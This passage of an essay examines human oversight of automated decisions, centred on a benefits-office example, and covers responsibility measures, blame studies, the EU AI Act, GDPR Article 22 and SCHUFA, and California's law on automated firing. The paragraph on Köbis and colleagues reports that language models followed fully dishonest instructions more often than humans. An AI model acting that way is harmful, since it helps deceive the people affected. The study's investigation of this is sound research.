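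The score is an average over many decisions, so it can't settle who was responsible for refusing one family. For single events, Douer and Meyer describe an earlier measure, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the person's choice would have made a difference. Suppose a refusal goes out unless two reviewers both object, and neither does. One reviewer's objection would have mattered only if the other had objected too, so N is 1 and each scores one-half. If one reviewer could have stopped the refusal alone, N is 0 and she scores 1. Even then, the measure shows only that her choice mattered, not that she had any way of knowing it was wrong.

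### How responsible people feel

People's sense of responsibility can also weaken as automation increases. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft and avoid collisions with different amounts of automated help. They measured intentional binding, the tendency to judge an action and its result as closer together in time when we feel we caused the result. With more automation, participants judged the interval to be longer. Researchers disagree about whether intentional binding measures a feeling of agency or just a belief about cause and effect, but participants also directly rated their own control lower as automation increased.

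When people feel less in control, they may be right. Douer and Meyer later ran two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both how much influence people had and how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were bad at the task. They relied too little on a much better system, and so took on more responsibility than was good for the results.

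A more worrying possibility is that people use the distance automation creates to do things they wouldn't do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a set of experiments published in *Nature*. In one task, participants were paid more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting them. Among those who only had to set the machine a goal on a range from accuracy to profit, 12% to 16% chose full honesty.

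This suggests that vague instructions make it easier to ask for dishonest results, because the person setting the goal never has to state the lie. The stakes were small, and the experiments measured cheating rather than guilt, so the explanation is less certain than the effect. In further experiments, language models carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human agents did. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

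A manager who tells the benefits software to "reduce overpayments" is in a similar position to the participants who set a goal. She might never order a caseworker to refuse people who qualify, but the software could meet her target that way. The office should therefore record managers' goals and require managers to write down which ways of meeting them are unacceptable.

### Whom other people blame

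Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested part of Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They described crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made an error, people blamed that one more. When both had made errors, people blamed the machine less than the person. This supports Elish's idea in a limited form. People seem to have let a human error partly excuse a machine's, but they didn't blame the driver more when only the machine had made an error.

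Potential jurors also react to whether a professional agreed with an AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor's treatment harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less liable than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting it in favour of standard care did not similarly reduce doctors' liability.

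Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) looked at missed diagnoses in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist whom a patient had sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. These were the shares who sided with the patient:

| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
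|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use one | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| It found the problem | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but people judged it more harshly if the AI had caught the problem. If the AI had missed it too, people were only slightly more lenient, if at all, than when the radiologist hadn't used AI. People were more lenient when they were also told how often the AI was wrong, presumably because a radiologist has better reason to dismiss an alarm if many alarms are false.

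These results give professionals a reason to follow the AI against their own judgment. A doctor who wrongly overrides it leaves a record that she ignored a warning. In the benefits office, a reviewer who feared this kind of blame might stop correcting the software, and holding her responsible would then make her worse at catching its errors. The office could reduce this pressure by giving investigators the software's error rate and judging her on the information she had at the time.

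All three studies used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and talk to each other before deciding. Neither medical study shows how often courts rule against doctors who use AI.

### The EU's AI Act

For "high-risk" systems, the EU's AI Act assigns one set of duties to the developer, which it calls the "provider", and another to the deployer. These systems include software for deciding who qualifies for public benefits.

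Article 14 covers the provider. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, it must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It has to build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

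- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, because it gives a reviewer neither more time nor a better view of the file. The article's other requirements are stronger. If a benefits system hid the income record, for example, a reviewer would find it very hard to interpret a refusal correctly, and the developer might have to change the screen. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require anyone to test them with planted errors.

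It bars deployers from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face matched in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities don't have to follow this rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a wrong match in these settings can deprive someone of their freedom.

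Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions for use, provide competent human oversight, monitor the system and tell the people affected by its decisions that they are using it, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The article also requires that overseers have the necessary training, authority and support. An office that gives its reviewers 86 seconds per claim would struggle to argue that it provides that support, even if the system's developer had complied fully with Article 14.

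Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months would be enough for a family that appeals after ten weeks. But if claimants have a year to appeal, the office should keep the logs for at least that year and until any appeal is over. Otherwise, the evidence could be gone before anyone asks for it.

None of these duties applied to high-risk systems in late 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A timetable from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline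 for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use. An office that installs its software early could have several years before the oversight rules apply to it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. That is a reasonable ground for delay, since developers can't easily comply before the standards exist. The amendment also weakened the general duty on AI literacy. Organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains.

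### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of benefits does.

The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A public benefits office would probably need a law authorising its system, and the claimant's protection would then depend on the safeguards in that law.

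In December 2023, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to use human approval of each result as a way around Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA could avoid the rules because it hadn't refused the loan, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

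The judgment moves responsibility back towards those who produce an influential score. It also means that putting a person at the end of the process doesn't automatically take the decision outside Article 22. If reviewers in the benefits office approve nearly everything after 86 seconds, a court might treat the software's proposals as the real decisions.

But the court didn't set a rate of agreement at which reliance becomes too strong. Agreement rates prove little, so the office would do better to show a court how many planted errors its reviewers catch. The case also concerned a score that one company passed to another, so the ruling applies less clearly to proposals within a single office.

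In its 2025 guidance, the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, draws four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Operators need a way to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that suit the role. The EDPS doesn't make individual operators solely responsible for meeting these conditions. Its guidance offers no legal interpretation, so courts don't have to follow it.

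The condition about intentions may be the hardest to meet. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. A reviewer with enough time and authority may still do what she thinks her managers want, which is another reason to record what the managers asked for.

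The GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments were still negotiating them after the AI Act amendment passed, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### California's limit on automated firing

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that will stop public and private employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), also requires a person to corroborate any such decision that relies "primarily" on a system's output. If that person can't corroborate the decision, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output.

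The employee must receive a separate written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision. The notice must also name someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a meaningful description of their data that the system used.

The main weakness is that a reviewer may corroborate the system's output with the data that produced it, as well as with personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker because his scanner recorded too few parcels, when the scanner was broken. A manager who talks to the worker's colleagues may discover the mistake, while one who checks the scanner data will repeat it, yet both would seem to have tried to corroborate the decision.

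The law doesn't define "primarily" either, but it sensibly puts the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The employer has the records, so it is in a much better position than the employee to show how the decision was made, and the burden of proof gives it a reason to keep good records.

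Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, which is small compared with a year's wages. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law and can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal costs. An earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages themselves, but legislators removed that provision.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses with harmless tools, HR Dive reported. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the 2026 bill too, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports.

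### Whether to keep a right to a human decision

Some critics think that laws like these protect the wrong thing. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl examines several reasons for the right in Article 22, such as making decisions more accurate and protecting people's dignity, and concludes that the right has achieved none of these aims. He wants the law to promote human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop, doing more to shape automated decisions in advance and to help people contest them afterwards.

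Much of the evidence on human review, including the analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, supports him on accuracy. The right may also do little for dignity if the person deciding spends 86 seconds at a screen that hides the relevant record. A claimant might reasonably find that more insulting than an honest statement that a computer had decided.

One reason to keep the right is that some claimants need somebody who can listen and has the power to make an exception. A woman who has just fled a violent partner may not fit any category on the form, and making the software more accurate on ordinary claims won't help her explain that. Supporters of the California law also think there is something wrong with an algorithm dismissing a worker, even correctly. Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the state's labour federation, called for human oversight to protect "the dignity of work" in a press release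 from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill.

Abolishing the Article 22 right before its replacements were working would also leave people with less protection. In late 2026, Article 22 already applied, but the AI Act's oversight duties and California's law didn't.

Honoring the right also takes less staff time if people exercise it after an automated decision. Suppose 30 claimants a day ask the benefits office to reconsider a refusal. At eight minutes each, their cases would take 240 of the reviewers' 1,440 minutes, while human approval of every claim uses all 1,440. These claimants can also point to what went wrong, so the reviewer knows where to look.

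It seems best to keep the right as a guarantee of a fresh decision by someone with the whole file, enough time and the power to change the outcome. On this version, Adams-Prassl and the right's defenders disagree less than they seem to, since he also wants people to be able to contest decisions after they are made. The law should stop treating a person's involvement in the first decision as evidence that the decision was sound. The office would still need random checks to find people who were wrongly refused but never ask for a new decision.

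### Blaming the last person or matching liability to control

Blaming the last person involved in a decision is quick, there is nearly always somebody to name, and people may be more careful if they know they will have to answer for mistakes. Sometimes it is also partly fair. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She neglected a simple duty. But according to the EDPS, American investigators also found that Uber's design did too little to keep drivers watching. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and decided not to charge the company.

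Punishing that driver might make other drivers more careful, but it couldn't improve the design of Uber's system. The benefits office has the same problem on a larger scale. Under the earlier assumptions, switching from hurried review of every claim to careful review of the riskiest ones would prevent 12 wrong decisions a day, or $4,800 of harm at $400 per error, without any extra staff time. Only the head of the office can make that change. If the reviewers are liable, the head has little reason to make it, and the reviewers may just reject more proposals to protect themselves.

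Economists of law often recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. For the quarterly-income fault, that is probably the developer, which could correct the software once for every customer. For the screen and the 86 seconds, it is the office. A reviewer should still face consequences if she ignores a record she had the time and means to check, but she shouldn't face them for choices other people made.

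Matching liability to control is harder than blaming one person. Several people usually share control, and a developer and an office could spend years arguing about who had how much. The ResQu score won't settle the argument, because it measures how much someone affects outcomes on average, not what they knew or could have prevented.

Companies might also respond by giving up control. If liability depended only on the control someone exercised when the error occurred, an office could remove its reviewers, let the software run and claim that nobody had controlled the refusal. The law should therefore count control that an organisation could reasonably have kept. The head of the office should answer for the decision to run a system without supervision.

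The family shouldn't have to wait for any of this. The office refused the claim under its own authority, so it should pay the missing support and cover any late fees on the rent as soon as the appeal succeeds. The office's contract with the developer can settle who bears the cost in the end. If the developer knew about the fault and hid it, it should repay the office. If the developer gave a clear warning and the head released the system anyway, the office should bear the cost.
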